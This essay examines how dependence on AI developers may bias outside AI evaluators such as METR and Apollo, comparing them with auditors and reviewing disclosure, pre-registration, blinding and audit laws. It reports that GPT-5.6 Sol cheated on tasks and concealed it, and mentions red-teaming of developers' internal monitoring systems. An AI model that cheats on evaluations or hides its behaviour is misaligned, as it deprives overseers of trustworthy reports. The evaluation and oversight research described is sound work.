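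Access can also run out, and an evaluator who has to ask again for every model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which is mainly about evaluation in Africa, recommends that developers grant access for several years at a time, including access to a model's internals where an evaluation needs it. But developers have fewer evaluators to choose from than a boiler manufacturer has laboratories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a young field in which the main specialist organisations are all in the United States and the United Kingdom, and each tends to concentrate on one kind of risk. This should make it harder to shop for a lenient evaluator, although a developer can usually choose to have no outside evaluation at all.

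### Permission to publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The contracts require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. Assessors must also keep the contract terms and OpenAI's information confidential, including the outputs of any model still unreleased when they want to publish.

METR accepted a requirement of this kind for its 2025 report on GPT-5 and noted at the time that no other report on its website had one. Sato, who works at METR, later listed what it had removed: some details of a checklist that OpenAI had completed, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of the removals affected METR's conclusions or tone.

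OpenAI had the same right over the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says at the start of the report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. According to METR, the two informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result, or make any other changes it considered problematic. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

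OpenAI describes the purpose of its reviews slightly more broadly, as ensuring "both confidentiality and factual accuracy". Checking facts is reasonable, since evaluators make mistakes and a developer knows its own model. But a company that dislikes a finding can often present its objection as a correction. The British Board of Agrément accepted much of the manufacturers' wording this way. METR's account suggests that nothing similar happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers can't compare the draft with the published text. Even whoever wrote the draft may not know what they would have written if the company had no power to block it.

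When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. METR published the review in May 2026 without redactions. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This was a useful protection because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions.

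Developers have good reasons to want some control over what is published. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the full text of an earlier Anthropic report with the public version. Anthropic had removed passages on topics such as how it filtered training data and how its models differed between generations. METR agreed that competitors could plausibly benefit from some of this and judged that the redactions struck a reasonable balance. Without METR's access to the full text, readers would not have had an outsider's word that the redactions were small and marked.

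METR's own secrecy rules cover more than the contents of reports. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only those working on the evaluation can see what the model writes. METR (2026) tells staff not to comment on developers using non-public information. They may discuss specific public findings, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to managing some task. These rules make leaks less likely, but they also leave the outsiders who know most about an unreleased model with little freedom to discuss it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive review procedures at developers could delay disclosures or discourage evaluators from raising concerns.

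### What METR left out

METR has described its accommodations in unusual detail. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. A footnote in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains the terms. The companies could not veto the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

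However, any company could leave the pilot without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company before asking for that approval, so a company could have read METR's assessment and then quietly withdrawn, much as a bond issuer can decline to publish a disappointing credit rating. Readers can't know whether any company besides the four named ones took part and then left.

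The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes dropped a point that would have made a company look bad, if it thought the point was hard to defend and had little bearing on its main findings. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

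METR says that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies it assesses, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions during it. It says the pilot was not meant to provide robust accountability and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. It still stands by its claims and conclusions.

Most of these choices can be defended individually. Careful writers cut weak claims that don't matter much. Shlegeris points out that comparing companies gives them a reason to share less information, so an assessor who wants their secrets may have to give up the comparison. But the footnote describes only unflattering claims that METR left out, so it doesn't show whether METR was as strict with weak claims that flattered the companies. The omissions bias the report towards the companies only if METR was stricter with the unflattering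 claims. In that case, the report would be biased even if every sentence in it were true.

This footnote is probably the best available evidence that dependence has affected what an AI evaluator reports, because the evaluator says so itself. It concerns peripheral parts of the report, not its conclusions. METR's assurance about the conclusions deserves some trust, since an organisation trying to hide its leniency would be unlikely to write such a footnote. But the assurance doesn't prove they were unaffected, because the agents in the valuation experiments also knew that their role had biased them, and they corrected for only a small part of the bias.

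### Benchmarks with interested backers

Evaluators also influence a model's reputation through benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. One of the best-known disputes concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that. Epoch disclosed the funding in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25 per cent, far above any earlier model. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributors.

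OpenAI's access to the problems was a better reason for concern than its funding, because a developer that has seen the answers can raise its score without influencing the evaluator. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent, and Epoch published the result. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power to get its earlier, higher score, so the gap doesn't prove that score was wrong. But an evaluator anxious to please its funder could have chosen not to run the test.

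Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking visitors to its website to choose between two anonymous answers. In 2025 Singh and colleagues reported that the site's operators had let some large developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The operators disputed the criticism, saying that it is not unfair if a company chooses to submit more models than its rivals.

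The arithmetic is the same as for shopping among laboratories. If 27 equally good versions receive scores with independent, bell-shaped errors, the highest score will on average exceed the true value by about two standard deviations of the error. The actual versions probably differed in quality, and trying several to find the best is ordinary product development. The ranking misleads people mainly when they don't know how many attempts a company made, or when the version that did well is not the one it releases. This can happen even if no voter favours Meta. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation of leaderboards as a documented problem and cites Singh's paper for it.

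Some evaluators sell to the companies they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Scale AI, which ran a private leaderboard while listing the developers OpenAI and Cohere among its customers. A firm that sells training data to a developer could design tests that suit that developer's model. It might also favour the model unintentionally if the same people write the training answers and judge the results.

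The researchers simulated the innocent version, in which evaluators favour a model because of shared taste, with two AI models in place of two firms' staff. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 prompts, and the researchers trained one new model on each set of answers. Both new models then answered 805 further questions, and GPT-4o and Claude judged which answers were better. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that model 49 per cent of the time. No money was involved, so the gap is evidence of shared taste rather than pliancy. Two AI judges are a poor substitute for a company's workforce, but the result suggests that separating evaluators from the sales team, as banks try to do, would not be enough if both sides of the business used the same annotators.

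### Have the findings changed?

No study appears to have compared AI evaluators' findings by who paid for them, as Oostrom did for drug trials. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* comes nearest in scale, with 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources, but it compares the topics they cover, not their findings. It finds that developers' own reporting on matters such as bias and environmental impact is sparse and often superficial. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) still called for research into when and how evaluators can be swayed.

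At present, it would be difficult to learn whether fees affect evaluators' findings by comparing Apollo, which takes fees from developers, with METR, which doesn't. Apollo mostly studies deception and METR has mostly measured what agents can do. If they reached different conclusions about a model, the difference in subject would be enough to explain why.

Evaluators have published many findings that reflect badly on the developers they assess. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard setup, in a report that OpenAI had the right to approve. METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, and found that Anthropic had counted one employee's missing answer as a "no". METR staff have also spent weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic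 and, with a Redwood employee, of OpenAI. METR reported publicly that they had found new vulnerabilities in both.

These findings rule out the possibility that the evaluator approves whatever it receives. They are weaker evidence about the conclusions that matter most to a developer. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, but agreed each time that the overall risk was low or very low. It reached a similarly reassuring conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not think could fully automate AI research.

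The obvious explanation is that the models weren't dangerous enough to justify any other verdict. METR based its agreement in May partly on evidence that Anthropic didn't control, including METR's own tests and months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating research. In its March review, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use. Readers can check that kind of evidence for themselves. But an honest evaluator and a pliant one would both approve a safe model, so readers can't tell from these verdicts what METR would write about a model whose developer wrongly called it safe.

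It is similarly hard to tell why a review changes between drafts. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, which is what a good review should achieve, but the numbers would also fall if a company talked its reviewer out of some objections. METR dealt with this well in its 2026 reviews by publishing one version on the report as it first received it and another on the report with the expected corrections, and by recommending that people read the first.

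An evaluator's conclusions can also depend heavily on how it interprets a finding and what it chooses to emphasise. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour as a somewhat reassuring sign about OpenAI, because the company had detected and reported it and so would probably detect worse tendencies too. A less friendly evaluator could have presented the same incidents mainly as evidence that OpenAI had trained a model that cheats and conceals. METR's position is coherent, and METR says it would worry more if future models showed fewer such problems, since they might have learnt to hide them.

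The sponsor's preferred result isn't always clear. A boiler manufacturer wants a low reading, but an AI developer wants customers and investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening test results to their own advantage, and that this makes people suspect evaluators of collaborating with them.

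In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI says it gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. There is a sound scientific case for this, since a test with a poor setup can miss a dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that increasing the token budget tenfold improved performance in one cybersecurity test by up to 59 per cent. But the advice is also likely to produce impressive scores, so an evaluator who follows it may be accepting the sponsor's preference and doing the safer thing at once.

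### How far AI evaluators resemble auditors

A commenter on Shlegeris's post compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, which kept quiet about Enron because the client was too valuable to lose. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning" but said Redwood was mostly not in that position, because it could survive without its official relationships with developers, though it would regret losing them.

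The comparison partly holds for METR. It names five developers it has run pilot assessments with: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In the simple model, a laboratory with five equally valuable clients gains by pleasing one of them whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. METR also has at least as much discretion as an auditor valuing a doubtful debt. The three ways of treating GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating gave results that differed by a factor of more than twenty, and a competent evaluator could give reasons for each.

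But METR's income doesn't come from those five companies. If METR were caught shading a report, its donors might leave as well, so getting caught would hurt it much more than the model assumes. Losing one developer would not cost METR a fifth of its budget, and it could still test that developer's models after release. Apollo, which charges the companies, is closer to the auditor's position. A developer can punish either evaluator mainly by withholding early access and inside information, which matter more as developers use powerful models internally for longer before releasing them.

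Unlike most financial auditors, some AI evaluators are motivated by concern about the harm that what they assess could do to the world. Apollo describes its purpose as reducing or preventing the development of AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks, and METR aims to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes. People with those aims have a reason to look hard for danger, but they might also exaggerate it, and donors who share the aims could reward them for doing so. That bias would usually run against the developer's interests.

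Commitment to safety can itself make an evaluator more pliant. Someone who believes that inside access may help prevent a disaster has a strong reason to keep it, and can let a redaction pass or drop a marginal criticism to secure the next, more important assessment. An auditor who makes a concession to keep a client is likely to recognise a commercial motive, whereas an evaluator can make the same concession for the public good. Moral seduction may therefore be harder to notice in people with better motives, though nobody seems to have tested this on AI evaluators.

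Auditors also have a stronger legal position, because listed companies are required to have audits. AI developers have mostly invited evaluators in voluntarily, although new audit laws are beginning to change that. A company that finds a voluntary evaluator too strict can stop cooperating without having to find a more lenient one.

### The case that evaluations do harm

Some critics on AI safety researchers' forums think evaluating AI models is a mistake. They argue that an evaluation can prevent harm only if someone then stops or changes the model, and that no law requires this after a worrying result. As far as they know, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to delay or withhold a model. They also argue that evaluation uses money and talented people that could go toward campaigning for such a law.

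The critics also object to where the burden of proof falls. Leading researchers warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The critics conclude that developers should have to show that their work is safe before continuing. Pre-deployment evaluation rests instead on the assumption that work may continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, and evaluators concede that their tests can't establish safety. In the critics' view, even an honest report that a model can't yet do something terrible does harm, because it makes politicians less worried than they should be.

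Critics say dependence makes this worse. Developers decide who gets access and on what terms, and many evaluators used to work for them or know their staff socially. The public hears "independent" and assumes that an evaluator's silence means nothing is wrong. One critic says insiders told him they could not criticize the companies publicly without losing access. His claim is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, and METR has published criticisms, so it can't be true of everything evaluators say. It may still be true of opinions that go beyond a particular report, which METR's staff rules restrict.

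Defenders reply that laws and evaluations depend on each other. Legislators are reluctant to require tests that nobody knows how to run, so it helps if organisations already have working methods when a political opportunity comes. They add that several jurisdictions now have AI laws, some of which evaluators helped to bring about. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which gained the power to demand proof that drugs work only in 1962, after a scandal and decades of weaker rules. Most legal systems permit an activity until someone persuades the legislature to restrict it, and evaluators did not create that burden of proof and can't remove it by closing down.

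Supporters of AI evaluations cautiously defend the close ties between evaluators and developers, noting that financial regulators also recruit from the banks they supervise because few other people understand the business. Critics answer that while a single former employee is useful, a whole network of them is a structural problem. Some supporters accept part of this criticism and want competent evaluators from outside the social circle that the companies and their assessors share.

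Anthropic corrected a risk report after METR's objections, and OpenAI says it changed its worst-case testing of an open model, gpt-oss, on outside assessors' advice, so the critics' claim that evaluations change nothing is too strong. But these were changes to reports and methods, which a developer can make without giving up much. The defenders would have a better answer if they could name a release that an outside evaluator had delayed.

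Whether the complaint about false reassurance is fair depends on how people read the reports. METR tells readers not to rely on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight, and explains in a footnote what OpenAI could have blocked. People who read those caveats should understand the evaluation's limits, but a minister who hears only that an independent evaluator found no unacceptable risk will probably take that to mean more than METR intended.

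## Which safeguards have been tested, and what did they change?

METR uses disclosure when it tells readers in a footnote what OpenAI could have blocked. Disclosure is usually the first remedy professions adopt for conflicts of interest, and sometimes the only one. It costs almost nothing and lets everyone carry on as before. But for it to work, readers have to guess how far the conflict has shifted a conclusion and correct for it accurately, and the disclosure must not make the evaluator behave worse.

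### Advisers who admit a conflict

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure by having 147 students act as either advisers or estimators of the value of coins in jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, estimators received a note in large bold type disclosing how the adviser was paid.

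Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48 on average. Those with a conflict suggested $20.16 when it was secret and $24.16 when it was disclosed to the estimator. Cain's dissertation of the same title compares these suggestions with the advisers' private estimates, which earned them a bonus if accurate. Disclosure roughly doubled the gap between the two, from $3.32 to $7.10. Estimators who read the disclosure moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, but the advice had risen by $4. They also earned less, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

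The coin jars were a slightly unfair test because nearly everyone undervalued them, so inflated advice was often closer to the true value. The average jar held $18.16, and the estimators who knew about the conflict of interest guessed $18.14 on average. They did worse only because their guesses varied more.

A second experiment avoided this problem. Its 261 participants advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser kept the same estimator for four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisers gave advice $31,351 above their own private estimates when the conflict was secret and $51,562 above them when they disclosed it. This time, estimators discounted the advice by about $14,000 more if they knew of the conflict, but the advice was about $19,000 higher. Estimators earned 87 cents a house instead of $1.37. A direct replication found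 the same effect on advisers but little effect on estimators' final estimates.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, give two reasons why an adviser might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. She may raise her figure to offset the discount she expects listeners to apply, or she may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some also read that whoever suggested the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings made no significant difference.

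Other researchers have found less harm. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* found that deceptive advice and mistrust were as common with disclosure as without it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments with good results from disclosure often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to some extent to the coin-jar results. The advisers' private estimates there hardly changed, so most presumably knew they were exaggerating. An evaluator who believes her own report has no guilt for disclosure to relieve, so these experiments are a poor guide to what she would do.

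### When disclosure helps

Disclosure can put social pressure on the person who receives it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry in which a man offered passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he gave no advice, 8 per cent chose the ticket, and when he recommended it, 20 per cent did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, they trusted him less, but 42 per cent took it. Refusing would have cost him his bonus and implied that he was biased.

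Most of the pressure to follow an adviser with a conflict of interest goes away if someone else discloses the conflict. In a laboratory experiment, 84 per cent of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed his own interest, compared with 52 per cent when a third party disclosed it. Letting people reconsider after the adviser had left had a similar effect. A buyer who never meets the engineer probably feels little of this pressure, but a regulator who deals with the same evaluators every month may feel a lot.

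Professionals may also respond better than students to disclosing a conflict of interest. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among financial and medical advisers, apparently by reminding them to put clients first. This norm could backfire with auditors, because their client is the company they audit, not the investor who relies on the report.

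The best results come when people can refuse a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) told advisers how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and had them advise someone who could see only a small corner of it. When advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, 67 per cent of those who had to disclose it gave advice too high to be of any use to the listener, compared with 33 per cent of those who didn't have to. When advisers could choose how they were paid, 63 per cent took the conflicted pay if their choice would stay secret, and 33 per cent did if they would have to disclose it. Listeners then got the right answer 35 per cent of the time with disclosure and 14 per cent without.

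A disclosure rule might therefore persuade an evaluator to turn down shares, gifts or consulting work. It does much less about a fee from the company she evaluates, because under the client-pays model she can't refuse the fee and keep the job. Competition doesn't solve this either, because evaluators mostly compete for sponsors. Their situation differs from the one in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for the clients they advise.

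Field trials have found that people notice disclosures but do little about them. The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, sent some patients a letter before their appointments if their doctor had industry ties worth $20,000 or more. Sah, who helped run the trial of about 1,900 patients, reports that 57 per cent knew about the ties afterwards. But their trust in the doctor didn't change, and they were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment, possibly because finding another doctor is hard for someone who is ill.

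Expert readers did no better. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly chose which of 838 reviewers at a medical journal would see authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. Those who saw the declarations did not factor them into their recommendations, according to UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), probably because nobody had told them how. Someone reading METR's footnote similarly knows that OpenAI had a right of approval, but not how much that should lower her trust.

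### Deciding in advance what will count

Pre-registration limits an evaluator's discretion by making her specify in advance which outcomes she will measure and how she will analyze them. Before lighting the burner, the boiler engineer would have to state how many readings she will take and how she will treat the margin of error.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). Researchers had registered the main outcome before publication for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

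The more outcomes a trial measures, the more chances a useless drug has to look effective. If researchers measure ten independent outcomes and use the conventional 5 per cent threshold, a drug that does nothing has about a 22 per cent chance of seeming to help on at least one. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success.

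Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. About 60 per cent of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Industry also stayed involved, contributing money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that either change might matter and that they can't show causation.

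The trial dates are another reason for caution. Kaplan and Irvin list 12 of the 25 later trials as starting before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Those researchers may have committed to an outcome before they saw the results, but the registry can't have made them do so before their trials began. The institute also had no drug to sell, so the fall in positive results is better evidence about researchers who want a success than about researchers who want to please a company. Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect was close to zero among registered psychiatric drug trials is more relevant to sponsors' influence, although few of her trials were registered.

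Elsewhere registration seems to have made less difference. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones. *Preregistration in practice* found no fewer positive results in pre-registered psychology studies than in others, though the pre-registered studies had larger samples. In a stricter version, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, registered reports tend to contain fewer positive findings, and 353 researchers who compared 29 of them with ordinary papers rated the registered reports' methods as more rigorous.

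Pre-registration takes little effort, but it doesn't correct a plan that already favors the sponsor. A manufacturer can, for example, register a boiler test at steady full load and follow the plan exactly. Plans can also fail when something unexpected happens. METR had a standard rule for scoring cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so much that METR didn't trust the resulting figure.

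### Experts who don't know who is paying

Experts can't favour the side that hired them if they don't know which side it was. In the experiment on adversarial allegiance, forensic experts' assessments diverged once they had a side, and real cases show much larger gaps. Health Imaging's *‘Alarming’ bias among doctors analyzing chest X-rays for black lung disease* describes a study of 63,780 X-rays from American miners' compensation claims. Doctors working for employers found no disease in 84.4 per cent of cases, compared with 51.3 per cent for doctors working for miners and 63.2 per cent for doctors hired by the Department of Labor.

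Some of that gap must come from each side choosing doctors it expects to agree with it. Such comparisons can also be lopsided in other ways. AuntMinnie's *The back story on asbestos x-ray B readers* reports that doctors hired by claimants' lawyers found lung abnormalities in 95.9 per cent of 492 X-rays, while six independent doctors found them in 4.5 per cent of their readings. But the researchers had collected X-rays that the claimants' doctors had already called positive, and a lawyer who defends asbestos companies had helped start the project.

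In *Blind Expertise* (2010), the legal scholar Christopher Robertson proposed blinding as a remedy for both selection and bias. A party to a lawsuit pays an intermediary, which picks a qualified expert, for example at random from a screened list. The expert gives an opinion without knowing who asked for it. The party can keep an unfavourable opinion private and then settle or hire an ordinary expert. To use a favourable opinion in court, the party must reveal every other blinded opinion it obtained on the same question.

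The last rule is meant to stop parties from trying one blinded expert after another. Suppose a laboratory passes 90 per cent of safe boilers and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and half of all boilers are unsafe. A buyer who sees one fail followed by one pass should put the chance that the boiler is safe at 36 per cent, lower than the 50 per cent for a boiler with no certificate.

Jonah Gelbach, another legal scholar, objects that this depends on the error rates. If the laboratory passed only 1 per cent of unsafe boilers but failed 40 per cent of safe ones, the same two results would make the boiler 96 per cent likely to be safe, so a second try would be well worth paying for. Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, answers that courts rarely know experts' error rates in such detail. Both agree that the court would not be misled, because it would see every blinded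 opinion.

Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical negligence trial. Having a blinded expert on one side roughly doubled that side's odds of winning. This gives a party with a good case a reason to pay for one, but the experiment did not test whether blinded experts are more often right. The evidence for that is indirect. The students who read the motorcycle file before learning their side disagreed less about the award, and blinding should protect an expert in the same way, as long as nothing in the file reveals which opinion the sponsor wants.

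Robertson describes a scheme in which each party decides whether to use blinding, although Schachtman Law's *Law Reviews and Altered States of Reality* objects that blinding would take control of a case away from the parties. A bigger limitation for evaluators is that certification usually has only one side. Even if the boiler engineer doesn't know which manufacturer sent the boiler, she knows that the manufacturer wants a pass. Blinding could still help with parts of the work. For example, one engineer could record the readings, and another who doesn't know the legal limit could decide which ones to discard.

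### Changing the auditor

Rotation rules limit how long an evaluator can keep a client. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and European Union rules generally make such companies change audit firms after ten. In theory, this interrupts the slow build-up of concessions that the moral seduction account describes. Rotation also makes each client worth less to the evaluator. The £100,000-a-year client that was worth £1 million to a laboratory would be worth only £271,000 if it had to leave after three years, less than the £500,000 expected loss from a false pass.

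Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same client, but the audits were still unreliable. Rotation shortens each relationship without changing who hires the auditor. The laboratory experiments are also discouraging, since advisers became biased within an hour.

A new auditor also knows less about the company. Carcello and Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts in the United States were more common in an auditor's first three years with a client than later. This could be because troubled companies change auditors more often. Italy is a better test because listed companies there have long had to rotate audit firms, whether or not they are in trouble. Cameran, Francis and colleagues reported in 2015 that the quality of audited profits there was lower in the first three years after a change than later. These results suggest that audits are worse for the first few years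 after a rotation because the new firm knows less about the company, though they don't prove that long relationships are harmless.

### Lawsuits and informers

Evaluators who are legally liable lose more if someone exposes a false pass. In one study, large consulting fees didn't stop auditors from issuing warnings. The researchers thought fear of lawsuits was part of the reason, but they didn't test this directly.

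Lawsuits are slow, and penalties deter less when they are far off. The German civil case over the dam at Brumadinho is still undecided nearly eight years after the collapse. Liability also has little effect on evaluators who sincerely think they are right, just as the agents in the valuation experiment didn't correct their private estimates to earn a $3 bonus. Heavy penalties may even make it harder for an auditor to admit last year's mistake. And courts have little reason to punish an evaluator who follows a lenient method exactly, as many carbon credit verifiers may do.

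Whistleblowers increase the chance of exposure because staff may know what a certifier doesn't. Kingspan's staff, for example, knew about failed fire tests that the company kept from the British Board of Agrément. In a 2010 study of large American corporate frauds, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees had exposed 41 per cent of those in health care and 14 per cent of those in other industries. Health care fraud often cheats the government, and US law gives people who report such fraud a share of the money recovered. The comparison suggests that rewards encourage reporting, although the industries differ in other ways. Protection from dismissal is a weaker incentive, since an informer may keep her job but find that nobody else in the industry will hire her. Both depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong, which is unlikely when a whole team's judgement has drifted together.

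### Keeping the people who know most

*The Shadows of Sunlight* argues that medicine should put less effort into disclosing ties to industry and more into ending them.

The usual objection to requiring strict independence is that it would exclude the people who know most. In Kaplan and Irvin's review, every later heart trial with a disclosure section had at least one author who consulted for industry, so a rule against such ties would have removed at least one author from each, perhaps the one who understood the drug best. In a small field, exclusion can also leave the remaining work to one or two organisations that nobody can check, as happened with research on lead.

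Recusal rules let experts with ties to a sponsor advise without taking part in the decision. For example, someone who has worked for a boiler's manufacturer can explain how the boiler works and answer questions, but she leaves the room before the others decide whether it passes. This keeps her knowledge available, though she may already have shaped how the others see the problem. Recusal also works badly where nearly everyone has a tie, because too few people are left to decide.

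Separate funding has better evidence behind it. The Gujarat reform, which included it, cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent while keeping the local audit firms and their experience. But it required someone with the authority to stop factories from choosing their own auditors.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Strength of evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to readers | How far readers trust a conclusion | Good evidence that readers correct too little; mixed evidence on whether it increases bias | May encourage exaggeration |
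| Disclosure of avoidable conflicts | The evaluator's decision to accept a side interest | Moderate: experiments by Sah and Loewenstein | Little use when the conflict comes with the job |
| Pre-registration | Discretion over outcomes and analysis | Moderate for some drug trials, mixed elsewhere | Can't fix a plan that favours the sponsor |
| Blinding | Knowledge of which side is paying | Moderate but indirect on accuracy; one experiment on persuasion | Hard to use when only one side wants a certificate |
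| Rotation | Familiarity and the value of future fees | Weak and mixed | Loses knowledge of the client |
| Legal liability | The evaluator's loss if exposed | Weak and indirect | Slow, and little effect on sincere bias |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | The chance of exposure | Suggestive: comparison between industries | Someone has to notice the problem |
| Recusal | Who makes the final decision | Little direct evidence | The expert may still influence the others |
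| Random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks together | The sponsor's power to choose and reward, and the chance of exposure | Strong in one setting: a randomised experiment in Gujarat | Needs an authority that can impose it |

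## Do the new rules for AI audits protect evaluators' independence?

American state legislatures have the kind of authority over AI developers that the Gujarat reform needed over factories. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits. Both states still let developers choose, pay and replace their auditors, and mainly restrict other ties between them.

### A compulsory audit in Illinois

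Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. Each must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with this part of the Act. No audit has yet taken place under the Act, so nobody knows how strict the auditors will be.

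Under the Act, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. Apollo Research already refuses fees that depend on the result, so the Act would change little for some evaluators.

The General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Shares presumably count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract would. This could matter soon, because *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, and lawyers could probably argue either way about whether Accenture could then audit Anthropic. The auditor's report must also describe any conflicts of interest among its staff and how the auditor manages them, but readers tend to correct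 too little for disclosed conflicts.

The Act is stronger on access. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act, but it can forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. METR has mostly had to rely on invitations, whereas an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to access. But the auditor will have to assert that right against the company that decides whether to hire her firm again the next year.

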